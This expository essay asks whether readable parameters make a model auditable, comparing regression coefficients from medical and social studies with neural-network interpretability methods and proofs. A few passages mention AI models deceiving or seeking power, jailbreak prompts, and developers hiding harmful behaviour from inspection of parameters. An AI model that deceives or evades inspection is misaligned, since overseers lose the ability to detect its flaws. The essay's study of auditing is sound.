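# Does seeing a model's parameters make it safe? Regression coefficients and neural network components compared

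## The belief that readable parameters make a model auditable

A regression model is an equation that predicts an outcome from one or more inputs. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a number, called a coefficient, and adds up the products. Doctors use these equations to estimate risks, lenders to score applicants for credit, and courts to judge how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Most of the equations fit on half a page, and people often call them auditable because an inspector can read every number. A neural network, the kind of model behind current AI systems, also applies numbers to inputs, but it may contain billions of these numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's parts do, and some hope their work will one day allow an inspector to vouch for a network. Econometrics and epidemiology offer a test of that hope, because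 analysts in those fields have long been able to see every parameter and have still drawn wrong conclusions.

Regressions and neural networks are both parametric models, which means the designer fixes the form in advance and a finite list of numbers then describes the model completely. An auditor who can read all of these numbers has parameter-level transparency. A safety guarantee is stronger because it establishes that, under stated conditions, a specified harm cannot occur or has a bounded probability.

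### What a coefficient states

Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023), in *On the uses and abuses of regression models*, go back over some hospital studies on which Carlin worked early in his career. In one, clinicians measured the kidneys of 180 children with urinary tract infections, to learn how much longer a kidney is when the infection has reached it. The analysis used two inputs, infection (1 for yes, 0 for no) and age in months:

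expected length in mm = β₀ + β₁ × infected + β₂ × age + β₃ × age² + β₄ × age³

The estimate of β₁ was 4.1, meaning that among children of the same age, infected kidneys were on average 4.1 mm longer than uninfected ones. The difference is the same at every age because the analyst chose an equation that required it, although the caption of the published graph presented the constant gap as a finding from the data. The age coefficients are harder to interpret. Even in this equation with five numbers, they have to be interpreted together, because a child's age can't change while its square stays fixed. β₂ therefore has no useful meaning alone, and the growth per month at a given age is β₂ + 2β₃ × age + 3β₄ × age².

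Logistic regression deals with outcomes that either happen or do not. It works with the odds, which are the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence, and it adds up coefficients on the scale of the logarithm of the odds. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur's example is a study of 282 cases of intussusception, a bowel blockage in small children that doctors treated with a gas enema. With three of the predictors written out and the others left at their baseline, the published results amount to:

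log odds of success = 2.31 − 0.87 × (symptoms for over 12 hours) + 0.89 × (palpable mass) − 2.04 × (5% dehydration)

Each coefficient is the change in the log odds when its input goes from 0 to 1 and the other inputs stay the same. Few people think in log odds, so analysts usually report the exponential of the coefficient, the odds ratio. Long-lasting symptoms multiply the odds of success by 0.42, whatever the other inputs are, but the change in probability depends on those inputs. Long-lasting symptoms lower the chance of success from 91% to 81% in a well-hydrated child with no mass, and from 57% to 36% in a child with 5% dehydration.

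Neither study estimated what would happen if a doctor changed one of the inputs. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur classify research questions as descriptive, predictive or causal. The kidney study was descriptive and the enema study was predictive. The printed coefficient looks the same in all three cases, but the estimand, the real-world quantity the analyst wants it to measure, differs and does not appear in the equation.

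### Weights, activations and components

Most of a neural network's parameters are weights, which multiply signals much as regression coefficients multiply inputs. But the network passes the results through a nonlinear function and then through many more layers, so a weight deep inside multiplies a quantity that already depends on earlier weights. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations, the values that parts of the network take when it processes an input, vary from one input to the next.

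A component claim is a statement that a particular part of a network does a particular job. The part, or component, may be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that carries information from one position in a text to another) or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted mix of many neurons). In a regression, the analyst chooses and labels the inputs before fitting the model. A network comes with no such labels, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three steps for supplying them: decompose the network, describe the parts and validate the descriptions. Decomposing a network neuron by neuron or head by head works badly, because single neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things.

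One tool researchers use is the probe, a small model, often linear, that they train to predict some property from a network's activations. Many probes are themselves regressions, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations rather than causal variables.

A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate concepts that are mixed together in individual neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes it in two steps. An encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of features, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them at zero. A decoder then approximately reconstructs the original vector from those few. Each feature is labelled by summarizing the inputs that activate it. The features therefore belong to the autoencoder, a second network that stands in for the original one.

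Other tools interfere with the network itself. In ablation, researchers remove or overwrite a component's activation and see how the output changes. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists replacements including zero, an average, a random value and a value from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations in one run with stored ones from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three runs. On "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts "Paris", and the researcher stores the activations. On "The Colosseum is in", it predicts "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its Eiffel Tower counterpart. If the prediction changes to "Paris", that activation was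 enough to produce the change in that setting. If the prediction stays the same, the relevant information is elsewhere.

Researchers use many such experiments to assemble a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to produce one behaviour. They then score the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces what the full network does. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

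### The argument, and what a guarantee would be about

People seldom spell out the belief that a readable model is an auditable one. Written as an argument, it has four premises, the last of which carries the conclusion:

1. An auditor can read every parameter of the model.
2. Each parameter has a settled meaning.
3. That meaning holds in the conditions in which people will use the model.
4. A competent reader can therefore rule out harm.

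Anyone who has the model file can read every parameter of a regression or a neural network. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a statement by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, emphasizes that researchers have complete access to a network's weights and activations, and that whatever happens inside is "fully observable if we just knew how to look". As that condition implies, being able to read the parameters isn't enough to know what they mean. Hardly anyone expects to audit a large network weight by weight, so the argument that networks are auditable has to rely on claims about their components, whereas the argument for regressions relies on coefficients.

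Regression coefficients have a much stronger claim to settled meanings than neural network components do. In *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of why some models are easy to understand, Räz (2024) credits linear models with four helpful properties. They have a simple geometrical shape, a flat surface over the inputs. Each parameter gives the strength of one input's effect. The inputs' contributions add up without interacting. A given change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere. Räz notes that the route from parameters to output is not straightforward in a deep network.

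Whether all this rules out harm depends on what the guarantee covers. It may cover the function computed (which output follows from which input), the world the data came from (whether the relationships in the equation hold there), or the consequences of use (what happens once people act on the outputs). Räz distinguishes the first two when he separates understanding a model from using it to understand something else, and he analyzes only understanding of the model itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) address use in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. On their account, a person deciding whether to deploy an AI system has to understand the safety argument and, separately, the system in the setting where it will operate.

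In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) retells a medical case that shows the difference between knowing what a model computes, whether that matches the data, and whether the model is safe to use. A model of pneumonia deaths assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Given readable parameters, an auditor could confirm that the function does this. Asthma patients in the hospital data did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would give those patients less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Someone who checked the arithmetic, and even the data, could have approved the model in good faith, because the harm appears only when the model is used.

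### Lipton's doubts and Rudin's case

Lipton's essay mainly criticizes loose talk about interpretability, and it distinguishes three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from its inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that fitting a linear model will converge on a unique solution, but they have no such assurance for deep learning.

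Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He grants that linear models are more algorithmically transparent. Simulatability, however, depends on size, and a regression with thousands of inputs may be harder to hold in mind than a compact neural network. Decomposability depends on the inputs. To match a deep network's accuracy, analysts often have to give a linear model heavily engineered variables that mean little to people, while the network works on raw data that people can at least recognise. The weights can also change with the choice of variables. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

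Räz accepts most of this criticism but thinks it doesn't show that linear models are uninterpretable. Every kind of model gets harder to understand as inputs are added, so size is not a particular problem for linear ones. Räz also argues that the vaccination coefficient raises a question about how the model relates to the world, while the function itself remains just as clear. This seems right as a defence of the word "interpretable", but it does much less to support auditing, since an auditor who asks about the vaccination coefficient usually wants to know about vaccines.

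Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a leading advocate of readable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that when decisions seriously affect people's lives, designers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation of a black box is a second model, and it cannot match the original everywhere. If it did, it could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when.

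Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that draws on more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, and suggests a rule against deploying a black box where an interpretable model performs as well.

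Rudin argues for transparency on practical grounds, and her argument does not show that a readable model is harmless. With a readable model, a judge could see, for instance, that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and could allow for that. This helps catch mistakes, but the data may still mislead, and Rudin herself says that confounding (when a common cause of two things makes one look like the cause of the other) "haunts a vast number of datasets". Most of her evidence also comes from tables of variables such as age and prior arrests, whereas a language model takes in raw text.

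Her objection to second models does apply to networks when they are explained with a sparse autoencoder, which is itself a second model. Ladner and Althoff describe a request whose most active features indicated pathogen culture. After a small paraphrase, the dominant features indicated workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would have let the request through. The autoencoder may not be the only cause of such shifts. In their tests on GPT-2, an older language model, replacing a single word with a synonym changed the network's own next-word prediction 21% of the time. The objection to second models does not apply to ablation and patching, because they act on the network itself.

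### Expectations of similar assurance from networks

Researchers still hope for something like an audit. Sharkey and colleagues write that progress in interpretability should provide "greater assurance" about how AI systems behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines the aim of interpretability techniques as providing evidence that a system is trustworthy, based on insight into why it behaves as it does.

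Amodei goes further and calls for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other flaws. He reports that Anthropic aims for interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is a sensible goal, but a test that finds most problems still misses some, so it can't guarantee that a model is safe. Elsewhere he comes closer to claiming a guarantee. He suggests that if researchers could look inside models, they might systematically block all jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and could set bounds on the range of possible errors.

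The expectation has critics within AI safety. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post written in reply to arguments like Amodei's, argues that interpretability is not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though its author admits to once believing it was. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warns that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

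A few researchers have tried to prove formal guarantees. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They then used what they learned from the weights to prove that accuracy could not fall below a stated level. They could prove tighter bounds when their understanding of the mechanism was more faithful.

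## What can be proved from the parameters alone

For a regression, a proof of this kind takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a clinic estimates the risk of a complication with this invented equation:

log odds = −4 + 0.05 × age + 1.2 × diabetes − 0.7 × treated

Age runs from 18 to 90, and the other two inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each input adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the others are, so an auditor can find the extremes by choosing the lowest-risk and highest-risk value of each input separately. The log odds are lowest for a treated 18-year-old without diabetes, at −4 + 0.9 − 0.7 = −3.8, and highest for an untreated 90-year-old with diabetes, at −4 + 4.5 + 1.2 = 1.7. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)), which rises with the log odds, so every predicted risk lies between about 0.022 and 0.85.

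The auditor can prove from the positive age coefficient that predicted risk rises with age for every type of patient, and can also calculate an upper bound on how fast it rises. At a predicted risk of p, the increase per year is 0.05 × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, so a year of age never adds more than 1.25 percentage points. Diabetes never adds more than 29 points. It adds the most for an untreated 68-year-old, whose predicted risk rises from about 35% to about 65%.

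These guarantees require no test data and no trust in the developer, and they cover patients the clinic has never seen. But they depend on the stated conditions. For example, if a clerk types 900 instead of 90, the log odds come to about 41 and the predicted risk is practically 100%.

The auditor can also prove that treatment halves the predicted odds, but this doesn't show that treatment lowers anyone's risk. A useless drug could produce the same coefficient of −0.7 if doctors gave it mainly to patients robust enough to tolerate it. The equation would be identical, so reading it can't show whether the drug works. Likewise, the limits of 0.022 and 0.85 apply to predictions, and the true risk for some group of patients may lie outside them. The proofs establish which function the model computes, but not whether its predictions match the world or what happens when people use them.

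### Questions that are easy for a sum and hard for a network

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how far the advantage of linear models extends. They studied models that take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer, and measured how the computing effort needed to explain one answer grows with the size of the model. Their linear model compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a cut-off. Their network passes weighted sums through several layers and replaces negative values with zero between them. The person asking for an explanation knows every parameter of either model.

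The clinic's equation can illustrate their questions. Suppose the model flags any patient whose predicted risk is at least 50%, which means log odds of zero or more. An untreated 72-year-old with diabetes has log odds of 0.8, so the model flags this patient. One question is how few inputs would have to change, at the same age, to reverse the decision. One is enough, because without diabetes the log odds would be −0.4, although treatment alone would leave them at 0.1, still above the cut-off. Another question is which facts are enough to fix the decision. At this age diabetes alone is enough, because the model flags a diabetic patient with or without treatment. A third question is how many of the possible patients the model would flag if the clinic knew only the age. At 72, it would flag two of the four combinations of diabetes and treatment.

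With two unknown inputs anyone can check all the combinations, but with 50 there are more than a thousand trillion. Barceló and colleagues' results show when a shortcut exists:

| Question about one decision | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that fixes it? | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
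| Does this particular set of inputs fix it? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the unknown inputs give a yes? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means that the number of computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which is usually manageable. For the other classes, nobody knows a method that stays within that limit in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a machine that could answer every NP question instantly.

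The shortcut for linear models is to rank the inputs by how strongly each supports the current decision and change them in that order. A network may have no such ranking, because whether an input supports or opposes the decision can depend on the values of the other inputs.

Counting the input combinations that a model flags is hard even for linear models, as hard as counting the selections of items that fit into a knapsack of limited capacity. However, Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient method can approximate the count for a linear model as closely as desired, while no such method exists for networks under standard assumptions. An exact count for a linear model is also feasible when the weights are small whole numbers. This covers published scores with coefficients rounded to one or two decimals, since multiplying them all by 10 or 100 gives small whole numbers. The count treats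 every combination of inputs as equally likely, so a clinic would need data on its actual patients to learn what share of them the model flags.

Which models are more readable depends on the question. For decision trees, the counting question is easy but finding the smallest sufficient set is hard, while the reverse is true for linear models. A combination of readable models may also not be readable. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that several kinds of explanation become tractable for a group of decision trees when the group is small, but that a small group size does not make them tractable for linear models.

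These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim that computing effort is the right definition of interpretability. The worst case still matters for auditing, because the developer may be dishonest. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide harmful behaviour in some models from any efficient inspection of their parameters.

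### Proofs built on an understood mechanism

Someone who understands how a particular network works may still be able to prove things about it. Gross and colleagues studied transformers with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the team ran the networks on all of them and found an average accuracy of 99.92% across 151 networks. Testing every input proves how accurate a network is, but it requires no understanding of the network and quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

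Shorter proofs use the mechanism, in which the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down and then copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues split the network into its separate paths and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about four million times less computation. When they relied on more of their interpretation, they reduced the computation by another factor of 16, but the guarantee fell to 70% at best, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only a few in a million. The networks were still right more than 99.9% of the time, so the guarantees fell because the proofs accounted for less of the networks' behaviour.

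A proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. At one point Gross and colleagues replaced each of four matrices with a simple approximation. Each replacement introduced a small error, but the worst possible combination of the four errors was so large that the guarantee became useless. For the clinic's equation, by contrast, assuming the worst about each input doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the worst values can all occur in one patient. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to build up across a network's layers, in which case the problem will get worse as networks get deeper.

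Later studies found similar gaps. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that adds numbers on a clock face with 59 hours. They found that the neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle to the area under a curve. The actual error was 3% to 5%, but the best limit they could prove quickly was 48% to 70%. They attributed the difference to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel.

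Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to test rival explanations of how small networks learn to combine permutations. Two earlier teams had published different accounts. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations of five objects, and every network got every answer right. When they turned one of the earlier accounts into a proof, it guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for all 100. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and the check ran three times faster than trying every input. The average guarantee was 50.4%, because for about half the networks it was close to zero. A failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, since the way the explanation was translated into mathematics may have made the guarantee too low, but here the failures led the researchers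 to discover that many of these networks worked differently from what their account described.

Other researchers try to prove claims about a network's components instead of the whole network's accuracy. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) studied standard image-recognition networks and proved that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region, not just for the tested examples. Circuits they found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the network after even infinitesimal changes to the input.

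Language models are harder to verify. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, including one that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. At the scale of GPT-2, Somani tried to find a circuit in the trained model and then verify it. This failed, so Somani replaced some attention heads with short programs, adjusted the parameters attached to them, and verified a three-connection circuit on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The paper's lesson is to "build the object we can verify", but the proof covers only the rebuilt model on those prompts. For the closely related task of choosing the right closing bracket, only a circuit with all 144 attention heads was exact.

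Two other projects stay closer to models as they are but prove less about them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about a network's attention for inputs close to a single given input. Ladner and Althoff prove a limit on the gap between GPT-2 and the autoencoders that stand in for it. Retraining one autoencoder with this test in mind reduced the limit by about 90%. Even so, of the 20 features most active on a sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the top 20 when synonyms replaced its words. Their method also analyses one layer at a time, because current verifiers can't handle the full model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise notes that the approaches of Gross and Hadad still operate on small models.

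Both a model's size and the need for a formal specification limit what can be proved. Gross and colleagues' method works for any property that someone can specify formally, but it can't prove a property without a specification. Writing one is easy for "returns the largest number" but much harder for "never deceives the user."

### Two parameters that exposed a hazard

People can also read parameters without knowing in advance what to look for, and in medicine this has caught dangers. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits the pneumonia project behind Lipton's asthma example. In the mid-1990s, the project's researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network assigned a higher risk to a patient who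 died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients.

The asthma pattern was first found in a separate model made of simple rules. The logistic regression also contained it, as a negative weight that the researchers could change by hand to zero or a positive number. They could also have repaired the network, for instance by removing the asthma input, but they worried that it might have other flaws they didn't know about. If pregnant women also received prompt care and did well, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. Anyone can test a network for a suspected flaw by changing an input and watching the output, but a readable model can also show possible flaws that nobody suspected.

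Caruana and colleagues then fitted a newer kind of readable model, which adds up one curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, to 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers on the original project hadn't recognised these last two patterns, although they had readable models of their own.

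Recognising a hazard took medical knowledge that none of the models contained. Caruana describes the episode in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The rule looked odd even to people without medical training, so the researchers asked the doctors about it at their next meeting. The doctors thought that the pattern was probably real and that the coefficient mixed the effect of the disease with the effect of the care it prompted.

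Whether that is an error depends on how the model is used. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is correct for actuarial purposes but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how they would fare without it. The data contained little information about outcomes without that care, so the corrected weight had to come from the doctors' judgement.

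The hazardous coefficient in the kidney case was public for 22 years. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. In 1999 Andrew Levey and colleagues published an equation for this estimate, fitted by regression on the logarithm of the filtration rate. The coefficient for Black patients was about 0.17, so the published formula multiplies their estimate by 1.18. A shortened version that many laboratories adopted used 1.21. Levey and colleagues attributed the higher estimate for Black patients to greater average muscle mass, which would lead them to produce more creatinine at the same level of kidney function.

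From the formula alone, an auditor could have proved that a Black patient always received a higher estimate than a non-Black patient with the same test results, age and sex. The harm came from combining that estimate with a rule that was not in the equation. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20 millilitres per minute. SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant recipients, uses this threshold to describe who lost time. If a Black patient's estimate was 17 before the multiplication for race, it was just over 20 afterwards, so the patient did not start building up waiting time. A non-Black patient with the same unadjusted estimate would already have been waiting for some time.

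In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a refitted equation without race. OPTN, the network that sets US transplant rules, voted in June 2022 to prohibit race-based estimates. The ban helped future patients but did not change the waiting time of those already on the list. In December 2022 OPTN's board approved a second policy, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, which took effect the following month. Transplant programmes had a year to review their lists and backdate the waiting time of Black patients who would have qualified earlier under an estimate without race.

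UNOS, the organisation that ran the network, reported that the corrections added a median of 1.7 years to patients' credited waiting time, and that 506 patients with corrected times received a kidney in the first six months. According to a later study that the American Kidney Fund summarises, more than 21,000 people had their waits shortened, and the change was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients.

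The kidney equation's developers published its race coefficient along with a reason for it, so nobody had to discover it. The reason made the coefficient look like a correction for biology, and reading the number gave little cause for alarm. Someone had to connect it with the waiting-list threshold and ask whether race was an acceptable stand-in for muscle to see the harm. Specialists needed a replacement equation to undo that harm, OPTN had to use its authority over hospitals, and hospitals had to find old test results for each patient. OPTN (2024) now tracks the effects through figures such as the number of Black patients listed before dialysis and deaths on the waiting list. Nobody could have calculated these figures from the equation.

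## Direct effects mistaken for total effects

Medical papers usually present a regression as a table in which each row gives one variable's coefficient, or a ratio calculated from it. Some rows may give a variable's total effect, meaning its effect through all paths, while others may give a direct effect, the part that remains when the analysis blocks some of those paths. The layout makes it easy to assume that every row measures the same kind of effect. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named this mistake after the table's usual position in a paper, just after a first table describing the patients.

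### One table, several kinds of effect

Westreich and Greenland imagine a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. Age and smoking may make infection more likely, and both also affect strokes in other ways. They are therefore confounders, and the analyst has to include them:

log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

Suppose this equation is correct, and that age affects smoking, HIV and stroke, smoking affects HIV and stroke, and HIV affects stroke. Then β₁ is the total effect of HIV, because no other variable in the equation lies on a path from HIV to stroke. But β₂ is only a direct effect of smoking. Smoking does some of its harm by making HIV infection more likely, and the equation leaves this out by holding HIV fixed. β₃ covers only the effect of age that passes through neither smoking nor HIV.

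When all the relationships are linear, the gap between direct and total effects is easy to calculate. If an outcome rises by a for each unit of X and by b for each unit of Z, with the other held fixed, and each unit of Z also raises X by c, then the regression coefficient of Z is b, but raising Z by one unit changes the outcome by b + a × c. With b = −1, a = 2 and c = 1.5, the coefficient is −1 and the total effect is +2. Someone who relied on the coefficient to lower the outcome would raise Z and increase the outcome instead. The total effect can't be calculated from the equation for the outcome alone, because that equation doesn't include c.

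Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured factor that affects both smoking and stroke. This factor could be stress. The HIV coefficient is still right, because stress is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the equation holds fixed. The smoking coefficient is now wrong even as a direct effect, because it mixes the effects of smoking and stress.

The age coefficient is wrong too, although age and stress are unrelated in this example. Smoking is a collider, a variable with two causes, and the causes of a collider become associated when an analysis holds it fixed. If people smoke more as they get older, a young person who smokes as much as an old one probably has some other reason to smoke, such as stress. Among people who smoke equally, the young are therefore more stressed, and the regression attributes some strokes caused by stress to being young. The analyst can't fix this by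 dropping smoking from the regression, because estimating the effect of HIV requires adjusting for smoking.

One column of the table now holds a valid total effect and two numbers that don't measure the effect of anything. If the analyst could measure stress and add it to the equation, the HIV coefficient would hardly change, while the other two might change a lot.

Westreich and Greenland's main remedy is to fit a separate model for each question. If there is no unmeasured factor, estimating the total effect of smoking requires a model with smoking and age but not HIV, and estimating the total effect of age requires a model with age alone. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page from the causal diagram software project DAGitty, gives the general rule that a reader can usually interpret at most one coefficient in a model as a total effect. The mistake is still common enough that *Associated-Factor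 Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026) devotes a section to it.

Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, measured how much this matters in real data. They used the records of 2,963,888 single births in California from 2007 to 2012 to estimate how much preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, raises the risk of preterm birth, before 37 weeks. They first fitted one model with every variable, as a typical paper would, and then fitted a separate model for the total effect of each of the other variables. The results are risk ratios, so 2 would mean that the risk doubles:

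| Variable | All variables in one model | Separate model for its total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia | 4.65 | (already a total effect) |
| Previous preterm birth | 3.56 | 3.91 |
| Alcohol abuse | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Less than 12 years of education | 1.12 | 1.13 |

A previous preterm birth raises the risk of preeclampsia, so holding preeclampsia fixed hides part of the previous preterm birth's effect. The education estimate barely changes because education doesn't affect preeclampsia in Bandoli and colleagues' causal diagram.

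The ratio for alcohol abuse changes most, mainly because of confounding by drug abuse. When Bandoli and colleagues removed preeclampsia from the model, the ratio rose from 1.49 to 1.61. It fell to 1.15 only when they also adjusted for drug abuse, which often accompanies alcohol abuse and also raises the risk of preterm birth. They hadn't needed to adjust for drug abuse when estimating the effect of preeclampsia, because they assumed the two were linked only through alcohol, an assumption they call strong and perhaps unlikely. In this study, confusing direct and total effects caused less error than failing to look for confounders of a variable that wasn't the original focus. Someone planning a programme against drinking in pregnancy might still have relied on the published ratio of 1.49.

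### Small babies and smoking mothers

Collider bias can be strong enough to make a harmful exposure look protective. Among low-birth-weight infants in US data from 1991, those whose mothers smoked had 0.79 times the mortality rate of those whose mothers didn't. If this ratio were the effect of smoking, smoking would prevent about a fifth of deaths among low-birth-weight infants.

The statistician Jacob Yerushalmy had reported this pattern decades earlier, and *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* (2017) summarises what he and later researchers found. Above about 3,000 grams the comparison reverses and smokers' babies die more often, as they do when researchers compare babies of all weights. The same reversal appears between twins and single babies, between older and younger mothers, and between mothers with and without high blood pressure.

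*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (2017) gives the collider explanation, quoting the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Babies can be small because their mothers smoked, or for other reasons such as malnutrition or a birth defect. If a small baby's mother didn't smoke, there must be another reason, and some of these are far more dangerous than smoking. Comparing only small babies therefore means comparing smokers' babies with an unusually sick group.

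An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. It compares 10,000 babies of non-smokers with 10,000 babies of smokers. In each group, 200 babies have a serious birth defect, which makes all of them small and kills half. Smoking makes another 800 babies small and raises the death rate among babies without a defect from 0.5% to 1%.

| | Non-smokers' babies | Smokers' babies |
|---|---|---|
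| Small because of a defect | 100 of 200 die | 100 of 200 die |
| Small because of smoking | none | 8 of 800 die |
| Normal weight | 49 of 9,800 die | 90 of 9,000 die |
| All small babies | 50% die | 10.8% die |
| All babies | 1.49% die | 1.98% die |

In this example, smoking helps no baby, but small babies of smokers are almost five times less likely to die than small babies of nonsmokers. If the records included birth defects, an analyst could compare babies with the same defect status, and the apparent benefit would disappear. Without that information, the analyst could do the calculation correctly and see no sign that anything was wrong.

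Some epidemiologists instead explain the real data by how the death rate is calculated. The usual death rate at, say, 32 weeks of pregnancy divides deaths among the babies born that week by the number born that week. The "fetuses-at-risk" approach divides by all the babies who had not yet been born and could have died, and the curves no longer cross. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* (2019) tries to reconcile the two calculations. It attributes the crossover mainly to births in high-risk groups peaking earlier in pregnancy, so that more of their early babies are in reasonable health.

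This is similar to the collider explanation, since both say that babies in the two groups are small or early for different reasons. But the collider explanation's remedy is to collect data on the missing causes, while this one's is to ask a different question. The collider explanation also depends on the unmeasured causes being common and deadly enough, which can't be determined from the diagram alone.

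Preeclampsia produces the same puzzle. According to *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (2025), its direct effect on infant deaths looks protective when researchers try to separate it from the effect of early birth. When a mother has preeclampsia, doctors often deliver the baby early to prevent a stillbirth, whereas other early babies may have been born early because something else had gone wrong.

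### Two experts and one rating

In 2014 Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, alleging that its undergraduate college discriminated against Asian American applicants. Two economists analysed Harvard's admissions data, Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University for the plaintiff and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, for Harvard. Both used logistic regression, and their models were broadly similar, but the economists disagreed about whether to include the personal rating, a number that admissions officers give each applicant for qualities such as leadership, self-confidence and grit.

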